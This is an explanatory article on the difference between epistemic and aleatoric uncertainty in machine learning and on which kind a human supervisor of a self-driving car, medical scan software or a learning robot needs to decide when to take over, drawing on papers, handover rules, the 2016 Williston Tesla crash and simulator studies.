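# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty: which one the human supervisor of an automated system needs

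## What the two kinds of uncertainty are and what a supervisor must decide

A prediction can be uncertain in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, so even a perfect forecaster with the same information could give only odds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the forecaster has not learned, and the outcome itself may be quite predictable. Engineers have long used the distinction to judge the safety of structures and power plants, and since the 2010s machine-learning researchers have applied it to automated systems such as self-driving cars and software that reads medical scans. A person often supervises such a system and has to judge, sometimes within seconds, whether to rely on it. Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty that person needs to know about.

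Suppose a self-driving car, with a person in the driver's seat, approaches a crossing on a familiar road. A pedestrian stands at the kerb looking at a phone. Some pedestrians in that position step out and some do not. The car's software has learned from many thousands of them, and it estimates a 50% chance that this one will step out. Now suppose the pedestrian is replaced by an inflatable figure that has blown off a shopfront. The software's training data contains nothing like it, but the software again outputs a 50% chance that the figure will enter the lane.

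At the crossing, 50% is a fair description of how pedestrians behave, and ten thousand more recordings of the same crossing would barely change the figure. The 50% given for the inflatable does not describe how such objects behave. It may still be tied to a lamp-post, in which case it will not enter the lane, and a system with some experience of loose inflatables would have given a figure near zero.

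Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains however many more examples of the same kind a system learns from, because the outcome can vary even when the inputs the system observes are the same. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the system's lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Total uncertainty is the prediction's uncertainty from both sources together. An input unlike those in the training data, such as the inflatable, is called out-of-distribution, and it is the standard example of high epistemic uncertainty.

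Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili has even odds of guessing either one correctly. They could look the word up in a dictionary, but they can't find out how the coin will land until it does. The two also differ when repeated. Ten flips give about five heads, but the word means the same thing all ten times, so a person who sticks to one guess is always right or always wrong. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on the reliability of engineered structures, drew attention to this effect, noting that epistemic uncertainty can link events that an analyst has treated as independent. The same should hold on the road. One pedestrian's decision to step out has little effect on what the next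 one does, whereas software that misjudges the inflatable today will probably misjudge it again tomorrow, in every car that runs it.

Most real predictions involve both kinds of uncertainty. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with an autonomous car. If the car accelerates repeatedly with the same force, it reaches a slightly different speed each time, and that variation is aleatoric. If its engineers know only that its mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg, that uncertainty is epistemic, and weighing the car would remove it. There can also be epistemic uncertainty about aleatoric uncertainty, when an outcome depends on chance and nobody knows the odds.

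More data helps only if it is the right sort of data. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which an unknown fact affects outcomes only in a situation that the training data never include. No amount of the usual data reduces the ignorance, but a single observation from the missing situation removes it. Likewise, recordings of ordinary crossings will not teach the car about inflatables.

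### What the supervisor can do

The person in the driver's seat is the supervisor, someone who watches an automated system and can take over, correct it or reject its output. At any moment she can let the car carry on, watch it more closely, or take control. The transfer of control from the system to her is called a handover. If a system only gives advice, the supervisor can reject the advice, as a radiologist does when she sets aside the software's reading of a scan and makes her own.

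An uncertainty estimate is supposed to help the supervisor choose what to do. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) explains that people may not question a model that is 95% confident in a wrong answer, but if the model reports high uncertainty, somebody can step in before the decision. This explanation concerns only the amount of uncertainty. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) considers it equally important to know why a model is uncertain. It lists referral to human experts, further tests and the collection of new data among the decisions that depend on uncertainty estimates.

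The driving scene suggests why the reason for the car's uncertainty could matter. At the crossing, the supervisor may be no better than the car at predicting what the pedestrian will do, and the sensible response is to slow down, which the car can do by itself. In front of the inflatable, she can help because she can see the rope and knows what ropes do. But this is only a plausible account of one scene, and it assumes that the car can distinguish the two situations and that she would react sensibly to being told which one it is in.

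### The entropy decomposition

To display either kind of uncertainty, engineers need to express it as a number. They usually start with an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task, commonly neural networks that begin training from different random settings. The models should agree where the training data determine the answer, but their outputs can differ elsewhere. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) reason in *DEUP* that if several networks are all compatible with the data but make different predictions for an input, the disagreement strongly indicates epistemic uncertainty at that input.

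The recipe measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. For an event with probability p, such as "the pedestrian steps out", the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A probability of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin flip. A probability of 99% or of 1% has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, and certainty has none. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, use entropy to split the uncertainty of a combined prediction into two parts. For an ensemble the split reads

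total uncertainty = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble members' averaged probabilities. The aleatoric estimate is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions, which is the unpredictability that would remain, on average, if we knew which member was right. Subtracting it from the total gives the mutual information, which measures how much the members disagree and serves as the epistemic estimate.

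Here is the calculation for four models that estimate the chance of something entering the lane:

| Outputs of the four models | Average output | Total (bits) | Aleatoric estimate (bits) | Epistemic estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

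When all four models output 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. When two output 99% and two output 1%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but about 0.92 bits are epistemic because each model is almost sure and they contradict one another. A supervisor who saw only the average probability or the total uncertainty could not tell these two ensembles apart.

The name "mutual information" refers to what the outcome would reveal about the models. Suppose the thing at the kerb enters the lane. If the models had split 99% against 1%, the odds that the first pair was right rise from even to 99 to 1. If all four had output 50%, the event gives no reason to believe one over another. The measure can be small even when the models appear to disagree badly. When their outputs spread from 80% down to 20%, the epistemic estimate is only 0.15 bits, because all four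 outputs are hedged to some degree and the formula counts most of the uncertainty as noise.

For quantities such as a speed or a distance, Depeweg and colleagues split the variance in a parallel way. The variance of the members' average predictions counts as epistemic, and the average of the variances they predict counts as aleatoric. They tested the entropy version on artificial problems where they knew the truth. Their model was a Bayesian neural network, which replaces the handful of members with a probability distribution over the network's internal weights, but the formula is the same. In one problem they drew 750 points from a curve with noise that varied along its length, with many points at the edges and in the centre and few in between. The epistemic estimate rose where points were scarce. The total uncertainty did not single out those regions, because the noise hid the rise.

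A system can also have high epistemic uncertainty about a situation that is not especially rare, if behaviour there is hard to learn. In one example, a simulation returns an agent to its starting edge whenever it crosses the opposite one. The epistemic estimate peaked in a corner by the far edge, although data were scarcest in a different corner, because behaviour near the far edge is harder to learn and takes more examples.

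These were small problems with known answers, and researchers dispute whether the same arithmetic measures what its labels promise in large networks.

### Expected loss and regret

The entropy decomposition uses nothing but the models' own outputs. A different way of drawing the line compares the model with the world, through its expected loss, meaning the average penalty its prediction would earn over many repetitions of the same situation:

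expected loss = unavoidable loss + regret

Aleatoric uncertainty corresponds to the unavoidable loss, which a perfectly informed predictor with the same inputs would still incur. Epistemic uncertainty corresponds to the rest of the loss, which such a predictor would avoid. Lahlou and colleagues call this part the excess risk, and *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) calls it regret. The penalty must be strictly proper, which means that only the true probabilities achieve the lowest expected loss. Otherwise a model could lower its loss by misreporting its probabilities.

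One such penalty is the log loss, −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. At the crossing, where the true chance is 50%, a model that outputs 50% has an expected loss of 1 bit, and no predictor with the same inputs could do better. A model that outputs 90% there has an expected loss of about 1.74 bits, of which 1 is unavoidable and 0.74 is regret. The inflatable on its rope will certainly stay out of the lane. A model that outputs 50% for it also has an expected loss of 1 bit, but a better-informed predictor would have a loss of 0, so the whole bit is regret.

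Lahlou and colleagues show that, in general, the unavoidable part of the log loss is the entropy of the true probabilities, and the regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. For the squared error of a numerical prediction, the unavoidable part is the variance of the noise, and the regret is the squared distance between the prediction and the true average.

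Alamri and colleagues work out how regret relates to the entropy formula. They draw imaginary outcomes from the models' predictions and score the true probabilities against them. The resulting expected loss contains the average entropy and the mutual information from the decomposition above, plus a third term for the distance between the ensemble's average prediction and the truth. Nobody can compute this third term from the models alone. Without it, the entropy formula misses mistakes that all the models share. In the roped inflatable example, if all four members output 50%, their disagreement is zero and the formula counts the whole bit as aleatoric, although by the expected-loss definition the whole bit is regret.

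Regret can also be low by luck. A model with no information about inflatables might output a figure near zero and so have almost no regret. Wizgall and colleagues object to calling this low epistemic uncertainty, since the model had no basis for its guess. They instead average the regret over every version of the truth that the data leave plausible. Epistemic uncertainty then combines the spread among those plausible truths, which reflects missing data, with the gap between the system's prediction and the best prediction the data would support, which reflects the model's poor use of the data it has. Wizgall and colleagues also say that the field has no universally accepted definition of either kind of uncertainty. A number labelled "epistemic" on a display may therefore be any of several quantities.

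### A split relative to the model and its inputs

Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric depends partly on the system's sensors. When the car at the crossing is in thick fog, camera images of an empty crossing look much the same as images of a crossing with somebody on it, and the software will keep confusing them however many foggy images it learns from. For a system that has only a camera, this uncertainty is aleatoric. Radar may detect the pedestrian through the fog, and adding it would make the uncertainty epistemic, because the system could then reduce it by learning from more data.

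Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen built this dependence into their definitions. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a refined model, and aleatory if the modeller does not. The classification is thus a modelling choice. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point for machine learning, using the example of two classes of objects that overlap on one measured feature but separate cleanly once the system measures a second. They add that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. An extra sensor, such as radar on a car, therefore tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty.

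Extra information can also come from a person. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, study questions that leave something out, such as "Who won the race?" A language model's uncertainty about the answer is partly aleatoric, because the question fits many races. The user can remove that part by naming the race, without retraining the model. Vashurin and colleagues therefore divide the unavoidable loss into the part that clarifying the input would be expected to remove and the part that would remain.

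"Aleatoric" on the car's display would mean that the outcome is unpredictable from what the car's sensors deliver to its model. The supervisor can sometimes predict it better because she notices things the model doesn't take into account. For example, she may see that the pedestrian has looked up and caught her eye, a cue that the car's cameras may not resolve or its software may not use.

### Where the terms come from

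"Aleatory" comes from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, according to *It's all in your head* (2026), an article on probability arguments. The two ideas are much older than machine learning. In a 1975 history of probability, the philosopher Ian Hacking found both chance in the world and degree of belief present from the subject's beginnings in the seventeenth century. Engineering risk analysts made the two ideas into working categories. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber and colleagues, 2023) credits Stephen Hora in 1996 and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen in 2009 with proposing that total uncertainty divides into these two parts. The analysts knew that the boundary was not always clear. A 2012 report on nuclear safety from PNNL, a US government laboratory, called the ambiguity well recognised and set out to test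 whether a study's conclusions held when an uncertainty was moved from one category to the other. In machine learning, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) finds the terms in work by Neil Lawrence in 2012 and Robin Senge and colleagues in 2014, and dates their popularity to Yarin Gal's work of 2016 and 2017, including a paper with Alex Kendall on computer vision.

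### Four answers

Researchers' arguments support four different answers to what the supervisor needs to see. The first is epistemic uncertainty alone because, as Kendall and Gal argued, it rises on out-of-distribution inputs and aleatoric uncertainty does not. The second is total uncertainty, because its source may be irrelevant to someone who has to decide now, an argument that Hüllermeier and Waegeman report is common among Bayesian statisticians. The third is both, shown separately, because different sources of uncertainty may call for different actions, as Vashurin and colleagues also observe. The fourth is neither, because Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that two categories cannot hold all the quantities people want from them, and that a measure of uncertainty should start from the decision at hand and the consequences of getting it wrong.

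## The case for telling the supervisor what the system has not learned

Researchers who favour an epistemic signal expect epistemic uncertainty to rise in unfamiliar situations while aleatoric uncertainty stays the same, so the signal would distinguish the inflatable from a thousand ordinary crossings. They also argue that a person can do more about a gap in the system's knowledge than about noise that affects both the person and the system.

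The usual source for the first claim is an experiment on images. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, trained networks on two tasks, labelling every pixel of a scene and estimating the distance to every point in a photograph. The distance network also estimated how noisy each of its answers was. Nobody gave it correct noise values to copy. It learned them from a penalty of roughly this form:

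penalty = error² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

Here σ² is the noise variance that the network predicts. A large σ² reduces the penalty for a big error but increases the second term, so the network does best if it predicts a large variance only where its errors tend to be large. This variance is the aleatoric estimate. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Kendall and Gal ran the network 50 times on each image, switching off a random fifth of its internal signals each time, and measured how much the answers varied. This technique, called Monte Carlo dropout, is a substitute for an ensemble that takes less computation.

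They then tested the networks on indoor rooms, after training one on outdoor photographs and the other on road scenes. The units differ between the two tasks, so only figures for the same task can be compared:

| Task and training images | Test images | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, a quarter of the outdoor set | Outdoor | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Distance, the whole outdoor set | Outdoor | 0.485 | 2.78 |
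| Distance, the whole outdoor set | Indoor | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Labelling, the whole road set | Road | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Labelling, the whole road set | Indoor | 0.264 | 11.8 |

In the distance task, the results fit the theory well. More training data reduced the epistemic estimate and barely changed the aleatoric one, and indoor rooms raised only the epistemic estimate. In the labelling task, indoor rooms raised the epistemic estimate almost ninefold, but they also more than doubled the aleatoric estimate. Kendall and Gal's statement that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar images is therefore too strong for their own data.

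The experiment shows that the epistemic estimate can detect unfamiliar images. It does not show whether the estimate warns of mistakes, because the paper reports no accuracy for the indoor images. On ordinary test images, the epistemic and aleatoric estimates ranked pixels by reliability about equally well.

The steadiness of the aleatoric estimate also offers limited reassurance. The network learns its noise variance from errors on training images, and nothing in that training determines what it should output for a room it has never seen. The estimate could therefore be low in exactly the situations the network has not learned to handle, which is a good reason not to show the supervisor this estimate on its own.

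### From unfamiliar images to a call for help

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to self-driving cars. It describes epistemic uncertainty as a measure of "familiarity", meaning how close a new situation is to those the system has already observed, and considers the ability to recognise unfamiliar contexts crucial for safety. Most of the proposal concerns how the car's own software handles uncertainty. For example, if the camera software misses an oncoming car's indicator, it should pass on its uncertainty so that the planning software allows for a possible turn. But the paper also suggests an alarm that sounds when the system cannot determine what to do and the passenger must take control.

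*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) explains why ordinary confidence scores are a poor way to decide when to alert the supervisor. A classifier divides its inputs into regions, one for each answer, and is usually least confident near a boundary between regions. Low confidence is a useful warning where training examples are plentiful, because the boundary then lies where the classes really overlap. Where there are no examples, the boundary's position depends on the assumptions built into the model, so an input can lie far from it and receive a confident answer that no data supports. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend that a person always examine inputs with rare combinations of features. They did this in a project to predict which IBM employees would resign, where the data might include somebody in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion and resembled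 nobody else.

Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, a survey of what a supervisor needs to know before she accepts a machine's recommendation. They write that she should disregard high confidence if the input is probably out-of-distribution. A record of 99% accuracy in testing does not help her much either, because she cannot tell from it whether the current case resembles the test cases.

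An alarm must also arrive in time. Kendall and Gal's network processed an image in 150 milliseconds, but 50 dropout runs often made such networks 50 times slower, which would mean about 7.5 seconds per image. Kendall and Gal left real-time epistemic estimates to future research. Varshney and Alemzadeh write that a system acting within milliseconds has no time to consult anybody and can only bring itself to a safe stop.

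### The argument from regret

The second claim, that a person can do more about ignorance than about noise, has a formal defence. If the supervisor sees exactly what the system sees, her expected loss cannot fall below the unavoidable loss, so taking over can reduce the expected loss by at most the system's regret. A handover also has drawbacks, such as the time it takes her or the danger of a sudden change of control, so it can be worthwhile only where the regret exceeds them.

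Software that reads medical scans might make 30 errors per 100 scans on each of two kinds. The first kind is blurred, and the software was trained on thousands of similar scans. The second kind shows an implant that was absent from the training data.

| Scan | Software's errors per 100 | Fewest errors the image allows | Most that a reader of the same image could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 30 | 29 | 1 |
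| Unfamiliar implant | 30 | 5 | 25 |

If the hospital wants a radiologist to read only the kinds of scans where she would prevent at least 3 errors per 100, she should read the implant scans and leave the blurred ones to the software. The hospital could not work this out from the software's total error rate.

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) turns this reasoning into a rule for systems that can decline to answer. Such a system usually declines when its expected loss is too high, but under this rule it declines when its expected regret exceeds a fixed penalty for rejection. The paper proves that this choice is optimal if only regret and rejections count. The true regret is unknown, so the system averages regret over the plausible truths, as Wizgall and colleagues do. For a Bayesian predictor under log loss, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes, this average is the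 mutual information from the entropy decomposition. For squared error, it is the variance of the average predictions. Engineers can therefore approximate the trigger with an ensemble.

The rule has a drawback that shows up when regret and total loss are measured separately on the cases the system keeps, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* does. In the hospital, the software keeps all the blurred scans and still gets 30 in 100 wrong. A radiologist with the same image could hardly do better, but the hospital may well want to know about the error rate, for instance to repeat the scan.

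Regret is also only an upper limit on how much loss the supervisor can prevent. If she has never seen the implant either, she may do no better than the software.

### Robots that ask for help

Robot-learning researchers have built machines that call a person when they meet something new. They started from DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Stéphane Ross and colleagues published in 2011. In DAgger, a robot learns to imitate a person, who supplies the correct action for situations the robot gets into by itself. Doing this at every step is tedious, so later versions try to limit how often the person has to act.

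In EnsembleDAgger (2019), Kunal Menda, Katherine Driggs-Campbell and Mykel Kochenderfer let the robot act only if its proposed action was close to the expert's and the members of an ensemble agreed on it to within a set variance. Otherwise the expert acted. In simulations of a balancing pendulum and a running robot, the method was safer during training than earlier versions of DAgger, and the robot learned better. But checking the first condition requires the expert's action at every step, so a human expert would have to pay attention the whole time.

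ThriftyDAgger, which Ryan Hoque and colleagues published in 2021, removed that requirement. The robot asks for help when the models in its ensemble disagree strongly or when a separate estimate of its chance of completing the task falls too low. The user chooses roughly how often the robot may interrupt, and the method sets both thresholds to match. When ten people supervised three simulated robots while doing a concentration task, both the people and the robots performed better than with the next best method. The second trigger matters for the dispute about what to show a supervisor because Hoque and colleagues did not think novelty was enough, since a robot can be in a familiar position from which it often fails.

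Disagreement between ensemble members can also be a false alarm. Suppose half of a robot's human teachers steered round an obstacle on the left and half on the right. Both routes are fine, but ensemble members may choose different sides, which looks like ignorance. Diff-DAgger (2025), by Sung-Wook Lee, Xuhui Kang and Yen-Ling Kuo, avoids this problem with a diffusion policy, a network that learns to recover good actions from versions corrupted with noise. The robot checks how well the network can recover the robot's next action. If the error repeatedly exceeds nearly all the errors on the training data, the robot calls for help. In stacking, pushing and plugging tasks, this method predicted failures better than ensemble disagreement, and the robots completed more tasks.

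Calling the supervisor when a situation is new also helps a robot that is still learning, because a demonstration then supplies data that the robot lacks. Another demonstration in a familiar but noisy situation teaches it little. But these methods assume that the supervisor knows how to do the task, which may not be true.

### The Williston crash

Several of these researchers cite the same accident. On 7 May 2016, near Williston in Florida, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph under its Autopilot driver-assistance system struck the side of a trailer crossing its path. The car passed under the trailer, and its driver died. Kendall and Gal, who begin their paper with the crash, attribute it to a perception system that mistook the white trailer for bright sky, and suggest that a high uncertainty estimate would probably have averted it. Varshney and Alemzadeh blame extremely rare circumstances,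 including the trailer's height and colour, and present the crash as a lesson in epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman repeat the lesson in their survey.

The official findings partly support them. NHTSA (2017), the US vehicle safety regulator, explained that the car would brake automatically only if its camera and radar agreed on a threat. The camera software recognised vehicles using a large collection of images of their rear ends, which did not include the side of a trailer as a "true" target. The radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. A trailer seen from the side was therefore outside what the system had learned.

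The engineers already knew that the automatic braking was not designed for crossing traffic. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers, and none had designed theirs for it. The NTSB likewise concluded in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the system was not designed to identify the crossing truck and did not identify it. The car's records contain no sign that it detected any object. An uncertainty estimate might have flagged the white patch ahead, but that is conjecture, whereas a plain list of what the system could not handle would have included crossing traffic.

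The explanation involving the sky comes from a Tesla statement, quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Tesla confirms first 'Autopilot' death after Model S slams into tractor trailer*, which said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky". DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) went further, reporting that the camera had failed to distinguish the trailer from the sky.

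If that is right, the failure was partly aleatoric. McAllister and colleagues give an over-exposed image as an example of aleatoric uncertainty. If the trailer and the sky produced nearly the same pixel values, more training pictures would not have helped, as with the pedestrian in the fog. The investigators' evidence does not establish how much contrast the camera had. The weather was clear, the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said glare was not a problem, but a sunlit white trailer can still look much like a bright sky. If the contrast was low, an alarm based only on epistemic uncertainty would have missed part of the danger.

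The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, together with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other, and NHTSA estimated that the truck was visible to the car's driver for at least seven seconds. An alarm triggered by either kind of uncertainty might have saved him by making him look up, so the crash is a good argument for warning inattentive drivers but a weak one for preferring the epistemic signal.

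### When the supervisor knows more than the system

The crash also shows the main weakness in the argument from regret. A driver who looked at the road could have seen the trailer even if the camera's image did not distinguish it from the sky, so he could easily have resolved uncertainty that was irreducible for the camera.

The system's aleatoric uncertainty is relative to its own inputs and need not be the supervisor's. Once her inputs can differ, the saving from a handover has four parts:

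gain = system's regret + value of her extra information − her own regret − cost of the handover

The value of the supervisor's extra information is how much it lowers the unavoidable loss. Her regret is how far she falls short of the best use of what she knows. An epistemic estimate covers only the value of the extra information.

The other terms can reverse the decision about the scans, in which case the epistemic rule would send the radiologist the wrong ones. Suppose she can read the patient's notes, and that a perfect reader of a blurred image and the notes would make 8 errors per 100 instead of 29. She makes 10. Ignoring her time, the handover saves 1 + 21 − 2 = 20 errors per 100, even though the software's regret was only 1. For the implant scans, suppose the notes don't help and she has never seen the device, so she makes 35 errors per 100 where a perfect reader would make 5. The handover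 then saves 25 + 0 − 30 = −5 errors per 100, which means it adds five.

The supervisor's information does not always favour a handover. Fog can block a driver's view as much as a camera's, and if the car also has radar, the car has the extra information and the second term becomes negative. Ranking situations by regret works if the other three terms stay roughly constant across situations. That may be true for a skilled robot operator who watches the same video feed as the robot, but it is much less plausible for a driver looking through a windscreen or a doctor who has met the patient.

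Defenders of selective handover can reply that the gain from handing over a case should be measured for the particular person who receives it, as methods known as learning to defer do. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed one in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), where a model trains partly on a decision-maker's past decisions and learns when to pass them a case. In tests with simulated decision-makers, some of whom had information the model lacked, the model and decision-maker together did better than when the model declined cases without regard to who would receive them.

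*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, 2020) gives the ideal rule for minimising errors when a classifier can defer to a person. The system should defer when the person is more likely than it is to be right on that input. The rule doesn't require information about what she sees or how she uses it, because her past successes and failures reflect both. At the hospital, she is right on 90% of blurred scans and the software on 70%, so she should read them. On implant scans she is right 65% of the time, so the software should keep them.

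This rule compares total chances of error and does not need to split them into aleatoric and epistemic parts. But it needs records of how the person performed on similar cases, and few or none exist for unfamiliar inputs. When the first implant scan arrives, the hospital can only guess how accurate the radiologist and the software are on such scans. With a reliable epistemic signal, the hospital would know that its comparison of the two rested on little evidence, but not which of them should read the scan.

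## The case for a single estimate of the chance of error

Supporters of a single estimate argue that a driver with a few seconds to act only needs to know how likely the car is to make a mistake, whatever the source of the uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, whose survey distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty, concede that this may be true of an agent forced to decide. They quote a weather example from Meelis Kull and Peter Flach (2014), in which a forecaster's best estimate of the chance of rain is 20%, but a lack of data makes that estimate uncertain. Another forecaster might give 20% based on decades of records. Someone about to leave the house has the same reason to take an umbrella in either case.

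### The handover rule

Let p be the chance that the system's next action is a mistake, C the cost of that mistake and T the cost of taking over. T includes the supervisor's time, the danger of a sudden change of control and the mistakes she is likely to make herself. If she leaves the system alone, the expected cost is p × C. She should therefore take over when

p × C > T

or, equivalently, when p is greater than T / C. If a mistake costs 1,000 and taking over costs 20, in whatever unit, the threshold is 2%. C. K. Chow published a rule of this form in 1970 for software that can decline to classify something.

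Watching more closely fits into the same calculation. Suppose it costs 2 and lets the driver catch half of the mistakes in time. The expected costs are then:

| Chance of a mistake | Carry on | Watch closely | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| 5% | 50 | 27 | 20 |

Watching is cheapest when the chance of a mistake is between 0.4% and 3.6%, and above that she should take over.

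The source of the uncertainty appears nowhere in these sums. Take an ensemble of 20 models that each estimate the chance of a mistake. In fog, all 20 put it at 5%. Beside an unfamiliar object, 19 are certain that the car will cope and one is certain that it will not. By the entropy decomposition, the total uncertainty is 0.29 bits in both situations, all of it aleatoric in the fog and all of it epistemic beside the object. The expected cost of carrying on is also the same:

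fog: 5% × 1,000 = 50

unfamiliar object: (19/20 × 0) + (1/20 × 1,000) = 50

The driver should take over in both situations, because doing so incurs a loss of only 20. If her display showed only epistemic uncertainty, it would read zero in the fog, and she would probably let the car keep driving.

Like the coin and the Swahili word, the two situations do differ when they recur. Over 100 foggy stretches the car would make about five mistakes, but over 100 encounters with the same object it would make either none or 100. A carmaker that could survive five crashes but not 100 would care about the difference, while a driver deciding what to do on one occasion has no such reason to care.

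Hüllermeier and Waegeman limit their concession to forced decisions. They point out that an agent can often refuse or delay a decision, or act to reduce its uncertainty first.

The source of the uncertainty does matter when the car can delay acting. Suppose it can first consult a much larger model, and the wait adds a loss of 5. Beside the unfamiliar object, the larger model shows which of the 20 models was right. The driver then needs to take over only one time in 20, and the average loss is 5 + 20/20 = 6. In the fog, the larger model also gives a 5% chance of a mistake, so she still has to take over and the loss is 5 + 20 = 25. Consulting the larger model is therefore worthwhile only when the uncertainty is epistemic. But the software can decide by itself whether to consult it, and the driver still needs only the chance of a mistake that remains afterwards.

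A handover is different because it is a kind of refusal by the system, and Chow's rule decides when to refuse using only the total chance of error, as long as every refusal carries the same loss. The source of the uncertainty matters only if it helps predict the loss from a human taking over, for instance because the driver copes better with unfamiliar objects than with fog. The source can also mislead, as in the hospital example, where the radiologist did much better on the blurred scans than on the unfamiliar implants.

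The rule requires a chance of error, which differs from entropy. If a classifier gives 70% to its best answer and 1% to each of 30 others, the entropy is about 2.35 bits and the chance of error is 30%. If it splits its confidence equally between two answers, the entropy is only 1 bit, but the chance of error is 50%. A supervisor who sees only total entropy could therefore worry more about the prediction that is less likely to be wrong.

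### An example from BMW

Engineers already combine the two kinds of uncertainty when they assess whether a car is safe enough to sell. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assessed its first system that lets the driver look away from the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They write that separating the two kinds can be difficult and is not crucial, because probability theory can include both in one estimate of risk. They add that the distinction still helps engineers understand and address the uncertainties of a complex system when data are limited.

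Werling and colleagues give the example of a car with a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner). The car brakes if at least two of the sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the camera never misses the pedestrian, the radar misses once and the lidar misses twice. Werling and colleagues average over all the failure rates that these results leave plausible, which gives chances of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002 that the camera, radar and lidar, respectively, will miss the next pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 11 in a million.

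This figure includes ignorance as well as chance. If the engineers took the observed rates at face value, they would treat the sensor with no misses as perfect and expect the car to fail only when the other two missed together, about twice in a million encounters. Allowing for the uncertainty that remains after only 1,000 encounters makes the estimate more than five times as high. A single estimate can therefore reflect what nobody has learned yet, provided the calculation accounts for it.

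The example supports calculating a single estimate more than it supports displaying one. Werling and colleagues write about approving a car for release, and the driver never sees the figure. The figure of 11 in a million also assumes that the three sensors fail independently. If heavy snow could blind all three at once, the real risk might be far higher.

### Drivers who saw a single signal

Several groups of researchers have shown drivers in simulators a single uncertainty signal. Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) studied 59 drivers of an automated car in simulated snow, some of whom saw a row of seven bars that represented the car's uncertainty. The drivers who saw the bars spent less time than the others looking at the road and more on other tasks, yet they took control faster when they had to. The bars apparently helped them save their attention for when it was needed.

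Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested an even simpler signal, a drawing of an uncertain face that appeared on the instrument panel in unclear situations. Every driver experienced both more and less reliable automation while doing other tasks, but only some saw the face. When the automation failed, the drivers who saw it had a longer time to collision, the number of seconds before the car would hit something if nobody changed speed or direction. They were also more aware that the system could fail, and trusted it more.

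A warning can lower trust, as the bars in the snow study did. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, suggest that this may be because the bars did not explain what was causing the uncertainty. But more trust is not necessarily better, because a supervisor's trust should rise and fall with the system's reliability.

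In a simulator study with 50 participants, Heesen and Baumann (2013, *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles*) compared uncertainty information with conventional alarms. Drivers who received the uncertainty information understood the system better and adjusted their trust more appropriately. This is some evidence that showing drivers the system's growing uncertainty works better than sounding an alarm only when they have to act.

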